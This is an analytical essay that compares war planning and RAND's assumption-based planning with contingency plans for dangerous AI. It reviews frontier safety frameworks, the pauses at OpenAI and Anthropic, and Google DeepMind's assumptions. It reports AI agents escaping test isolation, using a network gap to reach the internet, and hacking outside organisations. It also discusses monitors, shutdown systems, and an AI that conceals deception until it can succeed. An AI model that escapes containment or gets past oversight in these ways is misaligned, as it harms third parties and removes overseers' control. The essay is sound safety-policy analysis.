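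His successor, General Tommy Franks, cut the force to 275,000 under pressure from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who wanted a smaller army that could attack sooner. In one version of the plan, the ground war could begin with a marine unit and two army brigades while more troops were still arriving. After a briefing in August 2002, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, called Franks with concerns about the number of troops. He also warned Bush that he would become "the proud owner of 25 million people".

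These doubts changed part of the plan. In December 2002 Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who was to command the ground forces, persuaded Rumsfeld to accept a larger invasion force. McKiernan had an alternative ready and the authority to argue for it, but nobody of similar standing had a worked-out alternative for the period after combat. The Pentagon set up an office to run post-war Iraq only in January 2003, two months before the invasion.

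Secrecy made the doubts easier to ignore. One slide described the planning as "limited to a very small group", and after a newspaper revealed the project's code name, investigators questioned more than 1,000 people about the leak. McKiernan also complained that commanders received sets of slides instead of written plans and orders. A planner can write on a slide that a provisional government will exist without specifying who has to create it or by when.

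In their history of the war, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor fault the leaders for spending most of their effort on the easiest task, defeating a weakened army. They point out that the force was too small to guard the hundreds of sites where the government suspected Iraq kept its weapons. If the weapons had existed, looters or terrorists could have taken them. The plan was therefore inadequate even for the enemy the planners mistakenly expected.

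People still disagree about how much the planners were to blame for the failure. Salon acknowledges that later events undercut several of their assumptions. In May 2003, for instance, the American occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army, which the planners had counted on as a partner. It is hard to know whether Iraq would have been stable otherwise. But if a government can overturn one of its own planners' assumptions with a single order, someone with enough authority needs to defend that assumption, and apparently nobody did.

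### The plan or the planning?

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet in World War II, told officers at the Naval War College in Newport in 1960 that so many people had played out the war there that nothing in it came as a surprise. In Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*, the historian Craig Symonds gives a version of the remark that makes an exception for kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships. Another Hoover Institution essay treats the remark as part of a myth that the college won the war simply by doing its job well. Nimitz was speaking to the college's students 15 years after the victory, so he had little reason to dwell on what the games had missed.

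Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues more carefully that gaming contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively. The college used games to test strategies, ship designs and the use of aircraft in ways that exercises at sea could not. Both sides in the games had many aircraft, so officers who were not pilots learned what aircraft could do. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who attended the college, later commanded carriers in the war.

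The written plan deserves less credit, because by 1938 it was a vague compromise. The National Interest's *Could The U.S. Navy's War Plan Orange (For Fighting Japan) Be Used* compares the way officers wrote it to grinding sausage, with clashes between generations as well as ideas. Some of the most useful work, in the 1920s and 1930s, was on a joint attack by Britain and Japan, which the planners considered highly unlikely and which never happened. They decided to concentrate on the Atlantic and stay on the defensive in the Pacific. The Atlantic enemy turned out to be Germany rather than Britain, but the planners had already thought about fighting in two oceans by the time it became necessary.

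Revising plans and holding war games were not enough by themselves. The German staff did both, updating its deployment plan every year, but its revisions reduced the number of options. The American army and navy kept disagreeing about Japan, so more than one strategy stayed under study. The navy also preserved what it had learned, because its War Plans Division accepted only officers who had been through the games. Central Command gamed the collapse of Iraq in Desert Crossing but had forgotten the exercise within about three years, roughly the time it took Shell's business units to forget their consultants' methods.

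The United States had other advantages over Japan. Its shipyards could replace losses far faster, and it had almost two years after Pearl Harbor to build ships before the main advance began, so it might have won even with a worse plan. Germany had no such advantages in 1914, so the same quality of planning could have produced a very different result.

War Plan Orange is an encouraging precedent for nearcasters. The planners repeatedly asked how a war would go if it started soon, and their answers changed as treaties, bases and aircraft did. They could see that the need for sea power stayed the same from one version to the next, while the prospects of saving the Philippines got worse. But they assumed a war between two countries for so long that the assumption became something like an official future.

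### When the rivals are building AI

AI companies and governments also watch a few named competitors, estimate their progress from incomplete information, and may have to react within days. They can easily settle on one view of a rival, such as that it will never slow down. But a sound view can become wrong, as the American staff's view of Japan did after the oil embargo. A company could list events that might change its rival's behaviour, such as new export controls, a serious accident or a new chief executive, and reconsider its view whenever one occurs.

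A company can also repeat the Iraq war planners' mistake of preparing mainly for the contest it expects to win. Its leaders might plan in detail how to build transformative AI first but plan little for what to do with it. Karnofsky's list does include the question of how Magma should use a safe system. Someone senior has to be responsible for that part of the plan, with enough authority to delay the rest.

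The German crisis suggests a further precaution, which is to prepare a second plan in case a rival offers to pause. Suppose a company's only prepared response to a rival's breakthrough is to shorten its safety tests and release its next model early. It has booked the computing power and promised customers a date. If the rival then proposes that both pause, the company's leaders have to decide overnight who can stop the training, how to check that the rival has stopped, and when the pause should end. They may refuse an offer they would have liked to accept because they have no plan for carrying it out. A second plan would take some staff time to write and keep current. The German staff stopped updating their alternative plan a year before the crisis.

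War plans are a poor guide to seeking an agreement with a rival, because military planners work out how to defeat an opponent and leave the alternatives to diplomats. With AI, a government may need its rival's cooperation, since a misaligned system could harm both sides whichever of them built it. The United States and Japan limited their battleships by treaty for more than a decade, but American naval officers saw the agreement mostly as an obstacle to defending the Philippines. Battleships were also easy to count, and governments would find it harder to verify what a rival is training in its data centres.

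The comparison is weakest where the AI system itself is the danger. A navy can't lose control of its battleships in this way, so building them faster usually makes it stronger. An AI company that speeds up to stay ahead of a rival may be less likely to lose the race but more likely to lose control of what it has built. A game with only two human sides leaves out that second risk, so it makes the faster player look safer than it is.

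AI planners will also have much less time to learn about their opponent. Warships stayed in service for decades, so what an officer learned about Japan's fleet in 1930 was still useful in 1935, but developers replace AI systems within months. A company can hold far more than one big game a year, but if the system's abilities change between games, the players will need new test results each time to avoid practising against an outdated version.

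## Do AI developers and governments have contingency plans for dangerous AI?

A contingency plan for dangerous AI needs a trigger (the event or test result that activates the plan), a prepared response, someone with the authority to order that response, and rehearsal. Rehearsal is the easiest part to neglect. A hospital may have a backup generator and an engineer who knows when to start it, but if nobody tests the generator, the staff may discover during a power cut that it has no fuel.

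AI companies have published many triggers and planned responses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed work on their most advanced models, which shows how much they relied on plans made in advance.

### If-then rules

Developers set out most of these plans in frontier safety frameworks, which cover their most capable, or "frontier", models. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the developer names a danger, such as AI that can attack well-defended computer systems, and describes the level of ability at which the danger becomes severe. It then tests its models, and if one reaches that level, the developer is supposed to go no further until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky has written in favour of such "if-then commitments".

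The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's staff must halt further development until the company has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

A company can also act as if a model has already reached a threshold. According to Coulton (2025), OpenAI began planning in December 2025 as if its new models could pose a "high" risk. This is prudent when a test might miss a dangerous ability, though the company may pay for safeguards before it needs them.

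OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. The company's separate Preparedness Framework covers its own practices and may define catastrophic risk differently. An incident could therefore count as serious under one document but not the other, and staff would do well to decide in advance how to handle such cases.

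The frameworks have a more basic weakness as contingency plans, because each company writes its own rules, judges whether its models have met them, and can change them. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

One defence of the decision is that a careful company that stops alone leaves careless ones to build the technology. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines a company that gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and 60 per cent if a rival does. On those figures, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. The result can change if rivals might stop too. If a joint halt would raise the chance to 95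 per cent, and rivals would join with probability q, stopping is better when 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) is more than 0.8, which means q must be above about 57 per cent.

The commenter's argument is also about giving up the race. A company that pauses for a few weeks to repair a safeguard is still in the race, so the argument is a much weaker reason to drop a promise of short pauses. A company could also promise to pause whenever its main rivals do, and it would not have to pause if they refused.

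### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement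 learning run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI had partly prepared for this pause. It had defined the Critical threshold long before, and it acted on early signs without waiting for proof, which makes sense when tests are imprecise. But it had to revise its plan just when it needed it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company admitted that its safety rules were outdated and was rewriting them.

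The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent looked for other routes, found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, TechSpot reports, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to halt the run by hand.

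OpenAI therefore had a trigger and a prepared response for this run, but the response failed. A drill in which staff deliberately triggered the shutdown might well have exposed the fault.

OpenAI's wider pause looks improvised. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. That wording suggests that nobody had decided beforehand that a failure in one run would stop the others. OpenAI did make restarting conditional on confirming the repair and having people attack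 the system in search of further gaps. It also chose not to resume training the model involved.

By late October, OpenAI had resumed training and barred its frontier runs from the internet, as KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but OpenAI stopped work in September because of something a model had done. A model well below the Critical level can still break out of a badly secured test, so a company needs triggers for behaviour as well as ability.

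### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has since prepared a better response. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs OpenAI's models perform for research and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system also halts output if it breaks down. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that monitoring models can either raise an alarm or pause a job, depending on the risk. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

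The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If Control Room had been running on 20 September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once, the whole process could still have taken nearly 19 minutes. That is much better than almost three hours, but an agent can do a lot in that time, and halting its output does not undo what it has already done to someone else's computers.

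OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is a form of rehearsal. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), 日本時事新聞's Japanese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside use. It also describes monitoring that automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

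OpenAI now has most of a contingency plan for a single runaway job. Deciding whether to stop everything is harder, because a company-wide pause costs far more and gives managers a reason to hope that the problem is confined to one run. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If it applies that rule strictly, a failed assumption in the documentation could trigger a wider halt. OpenAI still calls full safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

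### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, when it learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

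No prepared trigger set off this delay. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the decision. TechSpot notes that Anthropic had earlier admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations, but Amodei described the delay as a precaution. Anthropic deserves credit for acting without waiting for an accident, but outsiders can't tell what would make it do so again. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of trigger, but only the company's leaders can know whether they have reached that belief.

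Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A schedule published before the decision would settle this. In the company's favour, Amodei announced other sacrifices at the same time, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Karnofsky allowed Magma 6 to 24 months. If Amodei is right, a real company in Magma's position could wait that long only if its American rivals also slowed down, and even then it might have to stop waiting near the low end of that range.

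### How much time does it buy?

A six-week delay in starting Anthropic's next model would probably do very little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress that the delay would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The project's forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next model starts late but can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime.

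The estimate leaves out some of the benefits Anthropic hoped for. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model will be better protected from its first day of training, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This has a clearer if-then structure than the six-week delay, because a new frontier model triggers a fixed response. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland to estimate how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives.

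| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Because the wait applies to each new model, the total delay can be longer than a single wait. The total grows slowly, though, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. But both sets are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

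In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the car to 85 when the driver should stop. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice in waiting. A company that has never held back a finished model will not know which teams depend on it or how they will try to get around the rule.

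Lifland's own proposal looks more like a military plan with a branch, because it includes a fallback if the first plan fails. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without China taking the lead. Someone would still have to decide when the talks had failed.

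### What governments have prepared

The most visible government preparations for dangerous AI aim to shorten the delay between an incident and officials learning of it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. But a loss of control counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. An incident like the Medicare breach might therefore not qualify even if it happened in California.

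The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could prevent one government from mistaking an AI that has escaped its developer for a deliberate attack by the other. The two governments would also need to agree on what each would do after a call, such as shut down certain data centres or share evidence about how the system behaved.

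A contingency plan also needs someone who can order a halt. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power works better for models on the market than for unreleased ones, such as the research model that escaped its restrictions in September. In the United States, Amodei proposes letting the government block a frontier model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees, but expects that officials will have to make disputed judgements because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

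People close to the technology think there is not yet a contingency plan for slowing AI development, and they are asking for one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow development deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. In its September policy proposals, OpenAI promised to push for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop.

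Governments have rehearsed some of the easier cases. In 2024 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies on security incidents involving AI, and in January 2025 it published a playbook based partly on those exercises. The playbook mainly covers how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks and weaknesses. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to its existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents. These preparations would help if criminals attacked an AI company or used AI to attack someone else. They would help less with an AI that its own developer can't control, because the developer may be the only organisation able to stop it and may have commercial reasons to wait.

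Governments may also have secret plans, as they do for war, so published documents can't show how well prepared they are. Secrecy would make rehearsal harder, since company engineers would have to take part. A useful exercise could replay the events of 20 September with government officials taking part, changing only one thing: the agent copies itself to a computer abroad before anyone stops the run. The company would have to decide whom to call, and the officials would find out whether anyone in government had the authority to act.

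## Which assumptions does an AI safety plan depend on?

In September 2026, OpenAI discovered by accident that its safety case for a training run depended on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. More than thirty years earlier, researchers at RAND had developed a procedure for finding such assumptions before they fail, which they called assumption-based planning.

### Why the US Army needed another method

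*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) traces the method to Army 21, an exercise in which the US Army tried to work out how it would fight up to 30 years ahead. Planners collected data on trends, extrapolated those that seemed important, and planned for the "most likely" world that resulted. This was reasonable during the Cold War, when they could expect the Soviet Union to remain the main threat for another 10 or 20 years, but then the Soviet empire collapsed.

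Dewar and colleagues think trend-based planning works if the most likely world has at least about a 50 per cent chance of happening. In uncertain times the chance can be much lower. If planners can imagine ten futures and give the most likely one a 15 per cent chance, the future they plan for probably won't happen. The RAND researchers therefore began with what the army's existing plans took for granted, which the army could find out.

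### The five steps

The first step is to list the important assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future that an organisation's plans or operations depend on, and it is important if its failure would force significant changes to them. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing". One example is the delay that Karnofsky allows Magma.

An assumption can matter a lot to an organisation without being load-bearing. The army assumed that it would fight alongside allies and spent heavily on preparing to do so, but it would have fought in much the same way alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its whole way of fighting depended on them.

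For Army 21, the researchers studied a draft of the army's future doctrine and interviewed the officers who had written it. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated and 8 unstated. They found the unstated ones by looking at the choices in the doctrine. An army that stresses attack over defence, for example, must be assuming conditions that make attacking more effective. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals much less, because any army would make it.

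In the second step, planners ask which of these assumptions could plausibly fail within the planning period, without having to predict that any will. The researchers asked 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess what the army now did. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Knowing nothing about the intervening years, the experts could not simply extend current trends, and their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, which threw doubt on the assumption that the army would keep a primary role in global stability.

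The third step is to define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. This was fairly easy for the long-range weapons, because a rival would probably have to demonstrate a counter to stealth or precision guidance before fielding it. It was much harder for the army's global role. A single United Nations peacekeeping mission would prove little, and participants in an army workshop could not think of any one incident that would settle the question.

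The last two steps produce actions to take now. A shaping action is meant to make a vulnerable assumption hold, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. In Dewar's example, someone has to drive to a dinner in an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

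The army could protect its assumption about long-range weapons by funding research into countermeasures and ways to defeat them. Planners find hedges by imagining that an assumption has failed, working out how they would respond, and identifying which parts of the response have to start early. One workshop group imagined a world in which the United Nations relied on regional armies for peacekeeping. The group redesigned the US Army around a small combat force of three to five divisions and a large reserve for work within the United States. They preferred this world to the existing one, so their shaping actions were meant to bring it about.

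### Shell's gas platform

Dewar and colleagues also describe a case from a book by Peter Schwartz. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract gas from the Troll field. The investment made sense if gas prices stayed as high as they had been for nearly ten years. But prices were high partly because European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their market. If relations with Moscow improved, those countries might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down.

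Shell's planners wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union reformed its economy and opened up to the West. Their list of people who might lead such a change included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which was a clear signpost for the scenario.

Shell hedged by trying to make the platform cheaper and by not buying other oil companies at the high prices of the time. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. Dewar and colleagues give Shell's research into a cleaner, better petrol as an example of shaping, because Shell hoped to sell the petrol at a higher price even if oil became cheap. The research could equally be called a hedge, since it would not keep oil prices up. The two categories overlap, so planners need not spend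 long sorting actions into them.

The Shell case illustrates the steps well but is weak evidence that they work. Schwartz had worked in planning at Shell, and Dewar and colleagues had to presume that the company responded to its signposts as planned. Shell also did all this without RAND's procedure.

### What the method cannot do

Assumption-based planning improves an existing plan, and it works best if the planners have made some hard choices. Researchers once applied it to a ranked list of all the equipment the army might want with an unlimited budget. The assumptions they found were too general to be useful, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. A safety plan that recommends every promising kind of research would have the same problem.

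The method also depends on the insight of its users, who can protect a plan only against failures they can imagine. They may have too many failures to consider, because M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 different combinations, or 31 for five assumptions. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying the failures one at a time unless there is a clear reason to think a particular combination would be especially serious.

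They admit that no short-term test can prove the method's worth. Following one plan for many years would not prove it either, unless someone ran a competing plan alongside it. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful, and on that basis they consider it a success. But planners can like a method that does them little lasting good, as Shell found with its internal consultants.

Dewar's book has somewhat better evidence, from cases in which the method revealed something the planners had missed. In late 2000 he and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, leaving it too little time to fix the weakness.

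### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan suits the procedure because Shah and colleagues state their assumptions openly. It is also still current. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it the best place to read their team's overall vision.

The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The developer first tries to train an AI that does what people intend. During training, other AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, which Shah and colleagues call "amplified oversight". In case the training fails, the developer also monitors the AI and limits what it can access, much as a company guards against a dishonest employee.

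Five core assumptions underlie this plan:

1. Developers will keep building the most capable AI in the present way, by applying large amounts of computing power and data to learning and search.
2. AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans.
3. Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
4. AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research further.
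5. General abilities will not make large sudden jumps unless computing power, data or research effort do. Shah and colleagues call this "approximate continuity".

### Likely to be true, or safe to be wrong about?

The second, third and fourth assumptions are cautious. If AI stalls at human level, arrives in 2045 or never speeds up its own development, Google DeepMind will have prepared for more danger than it faced. The drawback is that the company might otherwise have used the extra years for slower research with better results. But the safeguards would still work, so Google DeepMind could choose whether to relax its plan.

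The first assumption is probably true, at least for several years. Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and Shah and colleagues know of no rival approach that comes close to the present one. If the present approach stopped producing better AI, there would be less danger to guard against, and they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". But if a different approach replaced it, they would have to rethink the whole plan.

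A plan can be risky even when each of its assumptions is likely to hold, and checking them one by one might not reveal the risk. If a plan has five load-bearing assumptions, each independent and 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions by risk, which is roughly the probability that an assumption fails multiplied by its importance. By that measure, an assumption with a 5 per cent chance of failing, whose failure would ruin the plan, deserves as much attention as one with a 50 per cent chance of failing that would do a tenth of the damage.

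Approximate continuity is the most important of the five assumptions. It allows Google DeepMind to test its methods on today's models and correct any faults before the next models arrive. The plan can still work if there are some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model's score on a task rose from chance to above 90 per cent in one step, and the two they describe involved a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. On broad benchmarks, researchers could predict scores after a tenfold increase to within 20 percentage points. This is reassuring about very large jumps, but a model expected to score 60 per cent could still score anywhere from 40 to 80.

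In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the plan's assumption of continuous progress "scary as all hell". He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already fairly sudden advances, and that the plan leaves unclear how large a jump would be too large. He also points out that steady progress in ability can still produce abrupt changes in behaviour. For instance, an AI that gradually gets better at deception might never deceive anyone until it is good enough to get away with it. This second objection is more serious, because most of the evidence for continuity consists of test scores, which measure what models can do rather than what they will choose to do.

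A number would at least make the disagreement about jumps easier to settle. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a scale that could supply one. Individual benchmarks wear out within months or years as models reach the top scores, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the equation

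score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Google DeepMind paid for this work, and Shah and Farquhar write that they mainly wanted an indicator of accelerating progress. The plan allows for progress that is fast in calendar time, so to test continuity, planners would also need to forecast each model's capability from its computing power, data and research effort. A single score can also hide differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images. A sudden improvement in hacking might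 therefore barely change the overall score.

### Who has to act?

None of the five core assumptions is about whether people will do what is needed to keep AI safe. Planners can find the missing assumptions by asking who has to act for each part of the plan to work.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their safety plan depends on what other AI developers do. If one company blocks dangerous requests, a criminal can use a less careful company's model. Shah and colleagues also assume that dangerous abilities will arise in models built by large, centralised developers. If people could get the same abilities by combining components that are easy to copy, safeguards on one component would achieve little.

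Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats that many of its protections would work for society only if all the relevant organisations provided similar ones. But it also allows the company to consider what is already on the market when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If equally capable public models have few safeguards, another such model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. So if the assumption that others will provide similar protections fails, Google DeepMind could weaken its own safeguards when it should be turning to a hedge.

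Google's plan also depends on its managers acting in time. If safety researchers report that a model has become dangerous, someone with authority has to delay the product or stop the training and accept the consequences. The list of assumptions leaves this out. Thezvi comes close to it when he asks who would press the "big red alarm button" and what would happen next. He wants firm commitments in advance because there will be strong pressure not to press it.

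The framework only partly addresses his point. If a model reaches a critical level of ability in AI research, the company must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use. To develop the model further, the company needs adequate security but does not first have to make that judgement about deployment safeguards. Managers could therefore follow the framework and continue training a model that worries their safety staff.

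### The remaining steps

The table applies the last three steps to four assumptions from the plan and to the unstated one about managers. The thresholds are illustrative, not Google DeepMind's own.

| Assumption | What would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep building AI in the present way | A different approach overtakes it | A system built differently matches the best conventional model with a tenth of the computing power | Adapt safety methods to a new kind of system before scaling it up | Fund safety research that does not depend on present training methods |
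| General abilities do not jump suddenly | A model far exceeds what its inputs would predict | A model comes out 0.3 units above its developer's forecast on Ho and colleagues' scale | Increase computing power in small steps and test after each | Prepare to isolate a model that is much more capable than expected |
| People with AI help can judge the work of more capable AI | The AI's reasoning becomes unreadable, or its AI overseers miss or hide faults | Overseers miss more than 5 per cent of the serious faults that testers plant | Keep the reasoning readable | Build monitoring and access limits that work without readable reasoning |
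| Safety research speeds up as much as other AI research | AI turns out to help less with safety | For six months, AI gives safety teams less than two-thirds of the speed-up it gives other teams | Reserve computing power and the best models for safety work | Agree in advance to slow other research until safety catches up |
| Managers act on warnings from safety staff (unstated) | Commercial pressure, or confusion about who decides | In a drill, nobody orders a halt within an hour | Give a named person the power to stop a project | Let someone outside the project order a halt if that person does not |

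Google DeepMind has already started some of these actions. On difficult problems, current models generally have to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of bad intent. Shah and Farquhar describe one shaping action, research to help companies keep this reasoning readable for longer. Their team is also hedging by preparing monitoring and control methods for when it is no longer readable.

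A hedge can undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone facing a wild animal, who should stand firm and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start might provoke an attack. Similarly, if Google DeepMind's engineers come to believe that they can monitor a model without readable reasoning, they may be quicker to give up readable reasoning for speed. The company could avoid this by requiring the replacement monitoring method to pass its tests before anyone adopts an unreadable design.

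The assumptions in the table are also less independent than they look. A new approach to building AI could both bring a jump in ability and make the AI's reasoning unreadable, in which case the first three assumptions would fail together. This is one of the few combinations that deserve a separate scenario.

### Warnings that come too late

A signpost is useful only if there is time to act on it. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. Planners can safely wait if the warning will come early enough, or if they can respond quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

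A planner who waits for an alarm that AI progress has accelerated can lose months of preparation time. Suppose the alarm goes off when the best models are 0.3 units above the old trend. If progress doubled from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, that would take about six and a half months, and the models would gain 0.6 units in that time, or about 13 months of progress at the old rate. A company that waited for the alarm before starting a year-long project to secure its models would finish about a year and a half after the acceleration began.

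Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff set "alert thresholds" below the critical levels of ability to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often if progress makes the margin too small. This is a sensible way to allow for acceleration, but a margin that covers the time between assessments may not leave enough time to build a safeguard. The company also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches the critical level.

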